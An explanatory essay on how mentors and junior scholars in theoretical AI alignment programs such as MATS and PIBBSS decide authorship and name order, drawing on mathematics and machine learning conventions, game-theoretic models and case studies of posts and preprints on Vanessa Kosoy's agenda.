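# Authorship between mentors and junior researchers in theoretical AI alignment programs

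## How do these programs put a junior researcher to work on a senior theorist's problem?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of the research consists of experiments on existing models. Theoretical alignment researchers instead define mathematically what an agent is, or what it would take for one agent to trust another, and then try to prove what follows. MATS, a training program with offices in Berkeley and London, gives applicants the usual argument for this approach, which is that some of the hardest problems may not be solved by scaling up today's experiments, and that mathematical foundations will matter more once AI systems are much more capable.

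Several programs bring mathematicians and computer scientists into theoretical AI alignment by placing them with a senior theorist for about three months. The junior researcher is called a "scholar" or "fellow", depending on the program, and the theorist is called the mentor. The mentor usually supplies the problem, and may also supply definitions, a guess at the answer and an outline of the proof. The scholar works out the rest, or finds that the outline fails. If they get a result, they will have made quite different kinds of contributions to it, and they have to decide whose names go on it.

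### Agendas and the people who design them

Theorists in this field often work within an agenda, a connected set of definitions, conjectures and goals that someone pursues over years. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the clearest case with one designer. It aims at a mathematical theory of agents, systems that learn models of the world and use them to plan toward goals. Kosoy starts from machine learning theory and AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reasoner with unlimited computing power, and looks for what they leave out. Kosoy hopes to prove, under stated assumptions, that a particular method of aligning an AI system works.

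"This is the program I created," Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo, and the history she gave him partly explains how a research program comes to have a single author. She earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, worked in the software industry, and began posting her own ideas on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations concerned with that risk, liked the posts and started paying her. The group working on her program is still tiny. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, which sought money to hire a third researcher but raised none, listed a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel.

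Kosoy is senior to her scholars because she knows the agenda, not because of academic rank. They have to learn it before they can prove anything in it. On her forum profile, she describes herself as research lead of that group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and as a PhD student at the Technion in Israel. She typically looks for scholars who are PhD students or postdocs. She gave her winter 2024 MATS scholars a course of lectures, now public as *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, and she also keeps a reading list.

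Abram Demski, an independent researcher, has his own line of work on when one agent can justifiably trust another. He starts with the case he considers simpler, in which an agent has to trust itself.

The research agenda at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, belongs to the organization. A visitor with a background in statistical physics, who spent two weeks there in late 2025, explained it in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Testing might show that a model does something harmful on at most one in a million inputs. That bound is far too weak for a model that billions of people will use for years, and nobody can run enough tests to establish a bound like one in 10³⁰. ARC's researchers want to establish such a bound by understanding the model's internals. If they could show that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each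 with a probability below one in 10¹⁰, they would reach that bound without running the tests.

### The programs

MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, its largest to date. Theory is one of seven tracks, which also include empirical research, policy and biosecurity, so the arrangements discussed here concern a small part of the program. Each track divides into streams, and a stream is one mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda.

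The main phase of MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, as MATS moved to three cohorts a year. The winter cohort, which starts on 19 January 2027, will run for twelve. MATS pays fellows in the winter cohort $6,400 a month and covers their housing, meals and travel. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager employed by MATS. Midway through, fellows traditionally submit a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium.

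Participants can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a slightly higher stipend. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and about 80% are accepted. The list covers taxes, visas and student cards but has no entry on authorship.

The PIBBSS fellowship is smaller and recruits from fields that study complex behavior, such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology. Its parent organization, formerly also called PIBBSS, is now Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. The fellowship pairs researchers with AI safety mentors for three months. The summer 2026 round ran in London and paid $4,000 a month plus housing support. The first winter round, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, has about 20 places at $3,000 a month with accommodation. PIBBSS aims at PhD students and postdocs, and welcomes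 mathematicians, philosophers, physicists and ecologists, among others. Researchers at that stage presumably bring the conflicting authorship habits of their home disciplines.

Kosoy has taken on scholars through MATS and offered places through PIBBSS for summer 2026. In between, she planned her own summer program for two to four people but dropped it for lack of money.

### How a scholar gets a problem

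Kosoy's fellows choose a project from a list, alone or in a group. The typical project explains an idea already in the agenda in more detail or more rigorously than anyone has so far. The result is a post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for alignment research, possibly with proofs of some basic results that later work will need. This takes skill, and in an earlier call for scholars, MATS's *Agent Foundations*, Kosoy wanted people who had proved difficult original theorems and had experience of starting with a vague idea and "crystallizing it into something rigorous". In return, she offered a weekly group call, answers on a shared message board within a day or two, and detailed feedback on drafts.

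Demski chooses a topic with his scholars instead of offering a fixed list. He talks through the current state of his research with them, hears what interests them, and aims to settle on a topic "by or before week 2", according to MATS's description of his stream. By default he then meets each scholar for an hour a week and holds a two-hour weekly group meeting, which outside collaborators may join. He wants people who can read and write proofs and also have philosophical skill, because a strong mathematician without that skill might not see which assumptions and theorems are worth having.

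At ARC, the mentor and the scholar discuss projects and agree on one that suits both ARC's goals and the scholar's preferences. Most scholars there work on several projects, some with more than one mentor, and MATS estimates that a typical scholar spends a quarter of the time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. A scholar may try to devise an algorithm that estimates a network's output from its structure, or to find a counterexample to an algorithm someone else has proposed. ARC prefers people who can do useful research before anyone has stated the problem formally, as does the mentor of a related theory stream in London. MATS tells applicants that fellows in the London stream try out a few problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week.

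These arrangements differ in how clearly they show who contributed what. When a scholar takes an item from Kosoy's list, the idea almost certainly predates the scholar's involvement. A topic that emerges from two weeks of conversation with Demski may have no clear originator, and a year later the two people might honestly remember its origin differently. ARC's rotation gives more people some claim to a result. When a problem has no formal statement, the person who finds the right one has done part of the mathematics, even if someone else had the original hunch.

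### What a finished project contains

A MATS scholar wrote the forum post *Infra-Bayesian haggling* within Vanessa Kosoy's agenda. The scholar writes in the preface that "the idea originates from Vanessa" and that the post expands a draft of hers. The post is about several learning agents that play the same game repeatedly. Each agent has a finite set of hypotheses about how the others behave. It picks the most promising hypothesis that experience has not yet refuted, plays the best strategy for it, and switches to another when the others' moves contradict it.

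The scholar proves that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, this procedure will give the agent a long-run payoff at least as high as that hypothesis implies. To do this, the scholar sorts the agent's moves into repeating loops and the stretches between them, finds a minimum reward for each kind, and adds these minimums up. Mathematicians call a smaller result like this, proved on the way to the main one, a lemma.

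A conjecture is a precise statement that its author believes but nobody has yet proved. The post contains two labeled conjectures. One concerns games with a single Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. The scholar conjectures that, given enough hypotheses of the right kind, the agents will reach that outcome.

The reasoning for this is close to a proof sketch, an outline of a proof with steps still to fill in or check. Some hypotheses work like passwords, in that an agent expects the others to cooperate after it makes a certain sequence of moves. If all the agents happen to finish their passwords at the same moment, they all start cooperating, and no one's hypothesis fails. The scholar argues that with enough passwords of varied length, this should happen before the agents run out of them. Proving it is the first item on the post's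 list of future work.

Kosoy later reviewed the post and disclosed that she was hardly impartial, since the scholar had written it under her guidance and based it on her work. She thought its solution concept was novel and possibly important, but she judged the argument for convergence informal and wrote that "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present". So she and the scholar used the word "conjecture" slightly differently. If the conjecture is still vague, whoever makes it precise will have a claim to credit that falls between having the idea and proving it.

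### Posts, preprints and papers

A forum post appears immediately and can rely on earlier posts for its definitions. A preprint is a full manuscript that researchers put in a public archive before, or without, formal review. A conference paper has passed review by people the conference chose, and in computer science it often counts as much as a journal article. Kosoy's recent work includes a 43-page preprint, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), and a paper in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026).

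One piece of work can pass through more than one of these. The forum post *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (21 April 2024) reported a MATS project mentored by Kosoy and relied on an earlier post for some definitions. On 9 May, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) presented the results in a self-contained preprint of the same title, which formalized and extended definitions that the earlier post had only sketched. Moving from post to preprint can bring more of the agenda's older material into the text, and it gives people a reason to review the author list.

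The byline is the list of names under a paper's title. In an acknowledgement elsewhere in the text, authors thank people for help or funding without listing them as authors. Only the authors are responsible for the text. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview, Kosoy thanked seven people for reviewing a draft and finding errors, and added that any remaining flaws were her own fault.

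Anyone with a finished result faces three decisions that are easily confused: who counts as an author, what order the names go in, and how to describe in the text who did what. The order may carry a lot of information, or none if the names are alphabetical. The description may appear in a preface, an acknowledgement or a formal contribution statement. Making one of these decisions does not settle the others. A mentor can be absent from the byline and still be credited in the first paragraph with the whole idea, and when two people share a byline, readers may be unable to tell which of them wrote the proof.

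### Twelve weeks and a proof

A short program makes all of this harder. If the mentor and scholar settle the topic in week 2 of a ten-week cohort, eight weeks remain, and part of that time goes to learning the agenda and preparing a talk. MATS expects theory fellows to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper, a technical report or a formal result. But it also warns that theory takes longer than empirical work, and it expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the program. So a scholar may well reach the symposium with a conjecture, a proof sketch and two of the four lemmas the proof needs.

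The extension helps scholars who get it, but the 80% acceptance rate counts only those who apply. It also makes it slightly awkward for scholars to raise the byline with their mentor, whose endorsement they need for the extension. PIBBSS fellows have less to count on. For summer 2026, Kosoy mentioned a possible paid fellowship at CORAL for exceptional fellows, if there was money. The others go back to a thesis or a job and either finish the proof in their spare time or leave it unfinished. If the mentor or a later scholar then supplies the missing lemmas, the result may have an author nobody had in mind at the symposium, and the people who need to agree on the names no longer meet weekly.

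## What does the order of names mean in mathematics and in machine learning?

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically by surname, so the order doesn't show who did what. Machine learning researchers usually put the person who did most of the work first and the supervisor last. Theoretical alignment falls between these fields. A paper proving a theorem about learning agents could reasonably use either convention, and some readers will assume the wrong one.

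### Why mathematicians use the alphabet

The American Mathematical Society gives the usual justification for alphabetical order in a one-page statement, *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015). The society argues that in most branches of mathematics, collaborators pool their knowledge and skills, and nobody can divide the result between them afterwards. Asking who contributed which idea is often meaningless, because ideas grow out of complex discussions among all the partners. Naming a senior researcher might show who has more status, but not whose contribution was worth more.

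An earlier version, the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2004), also claimed that joint work almost always involves a few people "contributing equally". The society had dropped that sentence by 2015. The argument doesn't depend on it, because two people can contribute unequally and still be unable to say which of them an idea came from.

This reasoning suits a topic that Demski and a scholar find in conversation more than it suits a project from Kosoy's list. Even with a listed project, the mentor and scholar might prefer alphabetical order for the reasons *Every Author as First Author* (2023) gives. This order spares everyone an uncomfortable conversation, and it works well when contributions are hard to compare, as an idea and a proof are.

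Theorists disagree about alphabetical order. In *Ordering Authors* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow objected that co-authors rarely contribute equally, and that alphabetical order makes it hard to decide whether to add someone, because that person then counts as an equal. But he also came to regret departing from it. In 1990 he and his co-authors listed Carsten Lund, then a graduate student, first on a paper because Lund had made the key step. The order confused people who cited the paper and raised the question of whether Lund had contributed less to the papers that stayed alphabetical.

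The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein, in *Authorship policies*, lists authors alphabetically and adds a footnote explaining the order. He considers reordering a "low-bandwidth, noisy, superficial, error-prone" way to show that someone did something exceptional. He expects senior authors to describe their junior colleagues' contributions in recommendation letters instead. A mentor's letter helps a scholar apply for a job, but readers who see only the paper don't learn about those contributions.

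### First author and last author

In most of computer science the first author is the main contributor, and the last is the senior author who advised the work. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, a 2016 study of computer scientists' careers, tracked researchers as they moved from first author to last author. To do this, it had to exclude venues where alphabetical order was common.

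An author's position seems to reflect how much of the paper they wrote. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimated each author's share of the writing from custom typesetting commands in the source files. In 76,749 computer science papers, the estimated share fell steeply from the first author onward. In 1,194 economics papers, where alphabetical order is common, it was nearly flat. This method measures only writing, though, and a mentor's main contribution may be an idea.

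The last position is especially hard to interpret. The philosophers Handfield and Zollman point out in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) that the last author may have had the whole idea for the paper, or may be coasting on the work of junior colleagues. So a mentor who designed the agenda, stated the conjecture and sketched the proof would be listed in the same place as one who only read two drafts.

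Researchers also mix the conventions. According to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026), some researchers in human-computer interaction list names alphabetically, others order them by contribution, and still others fix the first and last names and alphabetize the rest. A mentor with three scholars on one project could easily end up using this mixed order.

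### How common is each convention?

A list can be alphabetical by accident. If two authors order themselves by contribution, they will land in alphabetical order about half the time. Three authors will do so one time in six, and *n* authors one time in *n*! (the number of ways to arrange *n* names). Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, devised a correction. He scored each paper as

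(*a* − 1/*n*!) / (1 − 1/*n*!),

where *a* is 1 if the names are alphabetical and 0 if they are not, and then averaged the scores. With two authors, an alphabetical paper scores 1 and a reversed one scores −1, so the accidental cases cancel out. The average estimates how many teams chose the alphabet on purpose.

In *Alphabetic order of authors in scholarly publications*, Fernandes and Cortez (2020) applied the same estimate to leading journals. Their computer science sample consisted of two machine learning journals and one about research software.

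The best evidence for learning theory comes from the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), where machine learning researchers publish theorems. In the contents list of PMLR's *The Thirty Eighth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2025), 105 of the 166 main papers with more than one author have their authors in alphabetical order. Of the 48 with exactly two authors, 35 are alphabetical, including one by Appel and Kosoy, and 13 are not. With Waltman's correction for chance, the estimated share of two-author papers that are intentionally alphabetical is (35 − 13)/48, or 46%.

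| Papers | Years | Deliberately alphabetical (estimate) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2007–2011 | 73% | Waltman |
| Applied mathematics | 2007–2011 | 46% | Waltman |
| Computer science, theory and methods | 2007–2011 | 33% | Waltman |
| Leading mathematics journals | 2018–2020 | 94% | Fernandes and Cortez |
| Leading computer science journals | 2018–2020 | 2% | Fernandes and Cortez |
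| COLT, two authors | 2025 | 46% | PMLR |

COLT has no single convention. Roughly half its two-author teams seem to list names alphabetically, and the others most likely list them by contribution. Conventions also vary across computer science. *Impact-Oriented Contextual Scholar Profiling using Self-Citation Graphs* (2023) compared eight subfields and found that alphabetical order was well above chance in theoretical computer science and programming languages, but much closer to chance in the other six.

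Name order is similarly ambiguous in physics, a field from which PIBBSS also recruits. In fundamental physics, *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) found that 79% of two-author papers listed names alphabetically and estimated that 56% were deliberately alphabetical. The last author was more senior in 54% of pairs, and the first author in 40%.

Alphabetical order is becoming less common. Waltman estimated that 8.9% of joint papers across all of science used it deliberately in 1981 and 3.7% in 2011. The American Mathematical Society counted over 75% of joint papers in mathematics as alphabetical in 2004 and almost 60% for 2009–2013, but these figures are harder to compare because the first covered only papers with a US-based author. Research Musings' *Order and disorder* also found a decline since 2010 among mathematics papers with five or more authors, which are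 unusual in the field. The leading journals in pure mathematics have evidently kept the custom.

### What can a reader infer from two names?

Suppose Baker and Young write a paper together, and a reader who knows nothing else about them thinks they are equally likely to order their names alphabetically or by contribution. Of 200 such papers, 100 would follow each convention. All 100 alphabetical papers would list Baker first, and so would about 50 of the others, assuming that surnames are unrelated to who contributes more. Baker would therefore come first on about 150 papers, 100 of which follow the alphabetical convention. Seeing "Baker and Young" raises the probability that the paper follows that convention from 1/2 to about 2/3.

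The order "Young and Baker" isn't alphabetical, so the authors must have had another reason for it. If the only alternative is contribution order, Young did more of the work.

The chance that "Baker and Young" is merely alphabetical depends on how common alphabetical ordering is in the field. It is 97% with the 94% rate from leading mathematics journals, but only 4% with the 2% rate from the computer science journals, where Baker almost certainly did more. With COLT's rate it is 63%, so the assumption of equal odds is not far off for the conference closest to theoretical alignment. Alphabetical order is stronger evidence of the convention when there are more names. Under equal odds, three names in alphabetical order are merely alphabetical with probability 6/7, and four with 24/25, but the typical paper by a scholar and a mentor has only two.

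These conventions affect scholars differently depending on their surnames. If Baker is the scholar, Young is the mentor, and Baker did most of the work, contribution order and alphabetical order both give "Baker and Young", so the order can't show that Baker led. If Young is the scholar and did most of the work, contribution order gives "Young and Baker", which shows readers that Young led. But alphabetical order gives "Baker and Young", and a machine learning reader will probably mistake Baker for the lead author and Young for the supervisor.

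A careful reader would not penalize Young on average. When the paper lists "Baker and Young", that reader would put the chance that Young did more at 1/3. When it lists "Young and Baker", which is rarer, the reader would put the chance at 1. The average over all 200 papers is 1/2. The harm comes from readers who treat every list as contribution order. A scholar may also have only one paper from the program, in which case a fair average over 200 papers helps them little.

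Researchers disagree about whether surnames affect careers in practice. Weber (2018), in *Alphabetical name ordering is discriminatory and harmful to collaborations*, finds the evidence of discrimination convincing, but Yuret, in *Does alphabetization significantly affect academic careers?*, finds no such effect among full professors in nine fields.

### Why would anyone keep a custom that ignores contribution?

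Handfield and Zollman studied the order of names with two models from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Their preprint lists their names alphabetically, with the footnote "Authors may or may not be listed in alphabetical order."

The first model has two players, Junior and Senior, who must agree on a convention for ordering their names before they know how much each will contribute. They can order names by contribution or always put Junior first. If both propose the same convention, they collaborate. If each proposes the convention that favors the other, they flip a coin to choose between the two and still collaborate. The collaboration fails only if Junior insists on always going first and Senior insists on contribution order. Each then publishes alone and gets exact credit for their own part, but they lose the extra value of working together.

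Readers in this model usually divide credit sensibly, using the order of names and what they know about the convention. But with a small probability they give all the credit to the first author, and with another small probability they give it all to Senior. The bias toward the first author creates the conflict, because without it each player would expect the same credit under either convention.

Handfield and Zollman then let more successful strategies spread through the population. Both conventions are stable, so a field can settle on either. Which one it reaches depends on who loses more when collaborations fail, because that side adapts faster by giving way. If seniors expect to contribute more, or run many collaborations at once, they learn to accept going last. If juniors have more at stake, they learn to accept contribution order. Evolutionary theorists call this the Red King effect,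 in which the side that changes more slowly gets the better terms.

The same equations apply if the two players are an author early in the alphabet and one late in it. But the explanation is then much weaker, as Handfield and Zollman acknowledge, because people called Zhang do not systematically have more to lose than people called Anderson. Handfield and Zollman think alphabetical order probably arose from convenience or historical accident. So the model may help explain why laboratory heads go last, but not why mathematicians list names alphabetically.

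In the second model, the convention is already in place, and both players know exactly how much each contributed. Each considers whether publishing separately would bring more credit. In a simple case, every split of the work is equally likely beforehand, and joint publication adds 10% to the value of the work. Under alphabetical order, readers credit each author with half of 1.1, or 0.55, so anyone who did more than 55% of the work would rather publish alone. Handfield and Zollman call this "main contributor resentment".

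Under contribution order, readers expect the first author to have done 75% on average, so they give credits of 0.825 and 0.275. A first author who did more than 82.5% will still leave, and so will a second author who did, say, 45% but gets only 0.275 ("second contributor resentment"). In this example, joint publication survives 10% of the time under alphabetical order and 20% under contribution order. Under either convention, it survives only when the real split is close to what readers infer from the order of names.

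Contribution order also did better in most of the cases that Handfield and Zollman computed. The exceptions were mostly valuable collaborations in which everyone expected very unequal contributions. Readers then learn little from the order because they already have a good idea who did the most.

The result deserves some caution when applied to mentors and scholars, because in the model either player can leave with a publishable share of the work. A scholar who has proved a mentor's conjecture can hardly publish the proof without the conjecture, and the mentor would be left with a conjecture and no proof. Both therefore probably have more reason to keep collaborating than the model assumes, and the model predicts fewer failures when collaboration is worth more. Handfield and Zollman call their approach "very preliminary" and want empirical support before any reform. In the preprint, they claimed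 that seemingly neutral customs encode the strategic adaptations of those with the most to lose, but in the published version, *The evolution of scientific credit* (2026), they claim only that the customs may do so.

### Random order and equal-contribution notes

Two people who cannot or will not rank their contributions could toss a coin to order their names. *Certified Random*, by the economists Ray and Robson (2016), explains why a private coin toss fails in a field that normally uses alphabetical order. If the toss puts Young before Baker, readers conclude that Young did most of the work, and Young gains a lot. If it puts Baker first, readers assume the order is alphabetical, and Baker gains nothing, so Baker should refuse to toss. A footnote explaining the toss doesn't solve this, because it is left out when other people cite the paper.

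Ray and Robson propose putting a symbol, ⓡ, between the names and having a professional association certify that it means random order. The symbol stays with the names in every citation. Over many papers, random order spreads the benefit of going first evenly across the alphabet. The symbol also helps scholars like Baker, whose names come early in the alphabet, get credit when they contribute much more. Once teams with similar contributions use it, "Baker and Young" without the symbol would mean that Baker did much more, just as "Young and Baker" would mean that Young did. Ray and Robson prove that in their model, random order would spread through a field that uses alphabetical order, and that neither alphabetical nor reversed order could then displace it.

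Ray and Robson prove their results only for two authors and leave larger teams as an open question. Co-authors could also cheat by adding the symbol to whichever order they like, so journals might have to run the draw themselves. The bigger problem for theoretical alignment is that the model starts from economics, where about 84% of two-author papers are alphabetical. Many alignment readers expect contribution order and would have to learn what the symbol means before it could help. It is also unclear who would certify the symbol for such a small group of researchers.

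Equal-contribution notes are easier to adopt because they need only a sentence in the paper. They also address the case in which Handfield and Zollman's second contributor walks away, where two people did similar amounts of work and only one can be listed first. *nnActive* (2025), a machine learning paper about medical images, explains its note in unusual detail. Jeremias Traub joined full-time in the last year of the three-year project, at first just to support Carsten Lüth. Traub's ideas improved the work so much that the two agreed to share first authorship. Paul Jaeger offered to give up the last position because he had left half a year before the end and missed the writing. Scholars and mentors could face similar questions when someone finishes a proof long after the program ends.

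But such a note, like the footnote about a coin toss, doesn't appear in citations, which still list someone first. The note may also overstate how equal the contributions were. *Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) analyzed 46,910 estimates by applicants for Canadian research awards of their own share in their publications. On two-author papers, first authors claimed 79% on average and second authors 49%. These add up to 128%, so people overestimate their own shares, but even scaled down to total 100%, the split is about 62 to 38. An equal division fitted the claims worse than any of the six other formulas tested.

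These figures suggest that junior researchers listed first usually believe they did well over half of the work. They do not refute the American Mathematical Society's position, because applicants had to pick a percentage range whether or not their work could be divided. A scholar who believes they did well over half gives up some credit by accepting an equal-contribution note, and should probably do so only if the mentor's ideas were worth as much as the proof.

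## Who has been named on the work these programs produced?

Three MATS scholars who worked on Kosoy's agenda each published a forum post as sole author and credited her in the text. When one of them turned the post into a preprint, Kosoy became its second author. No program appears to have a public rule requiring either arrangement.

### What do the programs put in writing?

MATS does not address authorship in its FAQ or its description of the theory track. It does tell fellows that each will work on "an independent research project" with a mentor's guidance, which makes the project sound like the fellow's own.

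SPAR, a part-time remote program that also pairs mentors with junior researchers, describes the project as the mentor's. Mentors propose it, choose the mentees and supervise them for 2 to 10 hours a week "as they move your project forward". SPAR's page for mentors has no authorship rule either. The program typically wants mentors with as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. Someone could therefore be a scholar at MATS and soon afterwards a mentor at SPAR, and might well see author order differently as a mentor.

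At AI Safety Camp, an online program, the person with the idea runs the project. According to the *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, project leads also need some research experience. They choose their team and guide its work for three months. A lead may be hardly more senior than the rest of the team, in which case no one has to decide where a supervisor's name goes on the paper.

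AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS and ARC don't seem to publish authorship rules, though any of them may give participants rules privately. MATS has at least one policy that it mentions to applicants only in passing. LawZero, a research organization, supervises MATS fellows. In MATS's *LawZero*, the mentors encourage fellows to work with others at LawZero, provided they respect "first-mentorship (as per MATS' mentorship policy)". This policy probably concerns who supervises a fellow, and it may or may not cover who is named as an author on the fellow's paper.

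Other research programs do have public guidance. Apart Research, which runs AI safety projects with junior researchers, has *Authorship Contribution Guidelines* that describe which contributions usually earn each position in the author list. The final order is decided case by case. Apart Research also expects a contribution statement, because a middle author may have built all of a project's infrastructure and yet have nothing to link to from a CV as proof. Some venues don't require these statements, so Apart Research always puts one on its own website.

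A scholar listed second because of alphabetical order has much the same problem as that middle author and could use the same remedy. Neuromatch, which trains computational scientists, suggests wording for thanking mentors in the acknowledgements in its *Publication and Presentation Policy*. It pays mentors for their guidance during the program, so those who aren't authors still get something for their time.

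### Who promises a first-author paper?

Several empirical programs tell applicants which author position to expect. The largest empirical stream at MATS is the "megastream", a group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations. MATS tells applicants that scholars in this stream often get funding to finish their projects afterwards, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". Scholars often work together on one project, so they may share first authorship.

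These mentors supply ideas too. Dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start of the program, and scholars spend about a week trying some out. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions. In this stream, as is usual in machine learning, having the idea evidently doesn't entitle anyone to be listed first as author.

Anthropic set a similar target when it announced its fellows program in 2024. The pilot was to give 10 to 15 fellows six months with Anthropic mentors, and the company aimed for every fellow to produce a first-author or co-first-author paper. For its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic describes a four-month program whose goal is "a public output (e.g. a paper submission)", and reports that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. The new goal doesn't mention author position, possibly because the program is shorter, and the omission isn't evidence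 that Anthropic's mentors are now listed first.

MATS has also used first authorship to judge how well scholars are doing. For the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors assessed 56 scholars and thought 77% of them could write a "first-author paper at top conference". This measure works badly for theorists, because surnames alone decide who comes first when a paper lists its authors alphabetically.

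No first-author paper is promised in any of the eight streams in the theory track description. MATS doesn't specify whose name comes first on the papers and reports it expects from theory fellows. The entries for Demski and ARC cover meetings, skills and the choice of topic. The stream on how neural networks represent the world internally comes closest to a promise, since its mentors want fellows "taking the lead on a relevant project of their choice". In machine learning, someone who leads a project would normally expect to be first author, but the mentors don't say this.

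Theory mentors would have two good reasons not to promise more. The work may not produce a proof in twelve weeks, or at all. And where papers list authors alphabetically, a mentor would have to break with that custom to put a scholar whose surname is late in the alphabet first.

In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS reports that its 446 fellows have "co-authored" more than 150 papers, a count that treats every author position the same. Its online list of publications also names the fellow separately from the authors. On the page for Cataltepe and Kosoy, a line above the author list identifies Cataltepe as the MATS fellow. That line shows who the fellow was regardless of the order of names, but it doesn't appear in a citation.

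### A post with one author and a preprint with two

Cataltepe's project built on string machines, a framework Kosoy had already proposed. The framework addresses a problem with automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read an input. Learning algorithms that model the world with automata tend to slow down as the number of states grows, and that number can become very large. If 30 automata have two states each, a single automaton that does the work of all 30 needs 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, even though descriptions of the 30 small ones would fit on a page. String machines are a language for describing a large machine by its parts, so that the length of the description reflects the machine's actual complexity.

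*Compositional language for hypotheses about computations*, posted in March 2023, is under Kosoy's name alone and is almost certainly where she introduced the framework it describes. LessWrong indexes the post under *Infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy's theory of agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world.

Kosoy's version didn't guarantee that a machine's output would stay at a manageable size. Cataltepe's post added a way to bound it by giving every component a whole number, its degree, that measures its size. The degree of a combination is at most the sum of the degrees of its parts. The post contains a proof that, for a machine with finitely many output states and under a mild condition, the degree of the output grows at most linearly with the degrees of the inputs.

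Chains of machines are harder to control. If each machine doubles its input, a chain of *k* machines multiplies the input by 2ᵏ, which is exponential growth. But if only log₂ *n* of the machines in a chain of *n* double their input, and the rest just add something, the doubling multiplies the size by 2 to the power log₂ *n*, which is only *n*. Cataltepe's post generalizes this. Growth stays polynomial if the number of multiplying steps is fixed or grows no faster than the logarithm of the chain's length.

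The forum version of Cataltepe and Kosoy appeared under a single username, alcatal. In the first sentence, Cataltepe describes it as a MATS project "under the mentorship of Vanessa Kosoy" and names the grant that supported it. The next sentence links to Kosoy's string machines framework without naming her as its inventor. Cataltepe writes "we introduce" for the new definitions, but mathematicians often write "we" even when they work alone, so the wording doesn't show whether the idea of assigning degrees came from Cataltepe, from Kosoy or from one of their meetings.

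The preprint followed 18 days later, listing Cataltepe first and Kosoy second. To make it self-contained, they had to state exactly what a transducer is (a machine that builds an output as it reads an input) rather than just copy Kosoy's definitions. They also report a technical question about one of their constructions that they couldn't settle. The acknowledgements cover only the funding.

Neither version gives a reason for adding Kosoy to the byline. The preprint includes more of her earlier material than the post does, which would be one reason, but she may also have contributed new mathematics or rewritten parts of the text. Footnotes on the first page identify Cataltepe as a MATS participant and Kosoy as "Mentor for MATS 5.0", the cohort they worked in, but don't show who proved what. Readers need these footnotes to tell scholar from mentor, because Cataltepe also comes first alphabetically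 and the order of names therefore doesn't reveal which convention the authors used.

### A mentor's idea under a scholar's name

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* came out on 20 May 2024, eleven days after the string machines preprint. According to the LessWrong index, its only author is the user hannagabor. Kosoy supplied the idea and a draft, which is at least as much as she contributed to the starting point of string machines. She is a co-author of the string machines preprint but not of the post.

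The scholar's stated aim was to describe a research direction accessibly for people who might want to work on it. But *Infra-Bayesian haggling* also includes mathematics that goes beyond explanation. The scholar proves a second proposition, which extends the payoff guarantee from an agent with a finite list of hypotheses to one with an infinite collection. This agent considers only finitely many hypotheses at a time, but it considers more of them when it gives more weight to future rewards.

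In one of the post's two conjectures, the scholar expects two such agents playing a game to settle into a repeating cycle of moves. Either the cycle would be close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, or one player would get only what it could have secured against any opponent, and the other would do as well as it can given that.

It is hard to tell who first made this conjecture. The scholar writes "I" in the preface and attributes "the idea" to Kosoy, but switches to "we" in the body and doesn't say who came up with each proposition or conjecture. Kosoy's idea certainly includes the learning rule and the hope that it leads to cooperation. Her draft may also have included the conjectures and some of the proofs, or the scholar may have found them while expanding it. Anyone who proves one of the conjectures will presumably cite the post, and the citation will credit hannagabor alone. Only people who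 read the post's preface will see Kosoy's part.

### A post about other people's theorems

David Matolcsi wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* while he was a scholar at SERI MATS (now MATS). LessWrong dates it to 28 February 2023 and lists him as the only author. Matolcsi compares what mathematicians can prove about ordinary learning agents and about Kosoy's. He concludes that the general guarantees for Kosoy's agents are still fairly weak, but thinks her theory may be getting closer to the problem.

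Matolcsi states the division of credit more exactly than anyone else here. He tells readers that none of the theorems are original to him; they come from the academic literature or from Kosoy's writings. He claims as his own the later examples, which explore the limits of the theory. In one, an agent has learned from experience that a hot stove burns its hand. If something unexpectedly good then happens elsewhere in the world, the theorems no longer guarantee that the agent will avoid the stove. Matolcsi found this strange, and in the comments he still considered it a real problem, though perhaps an unavoidable one.

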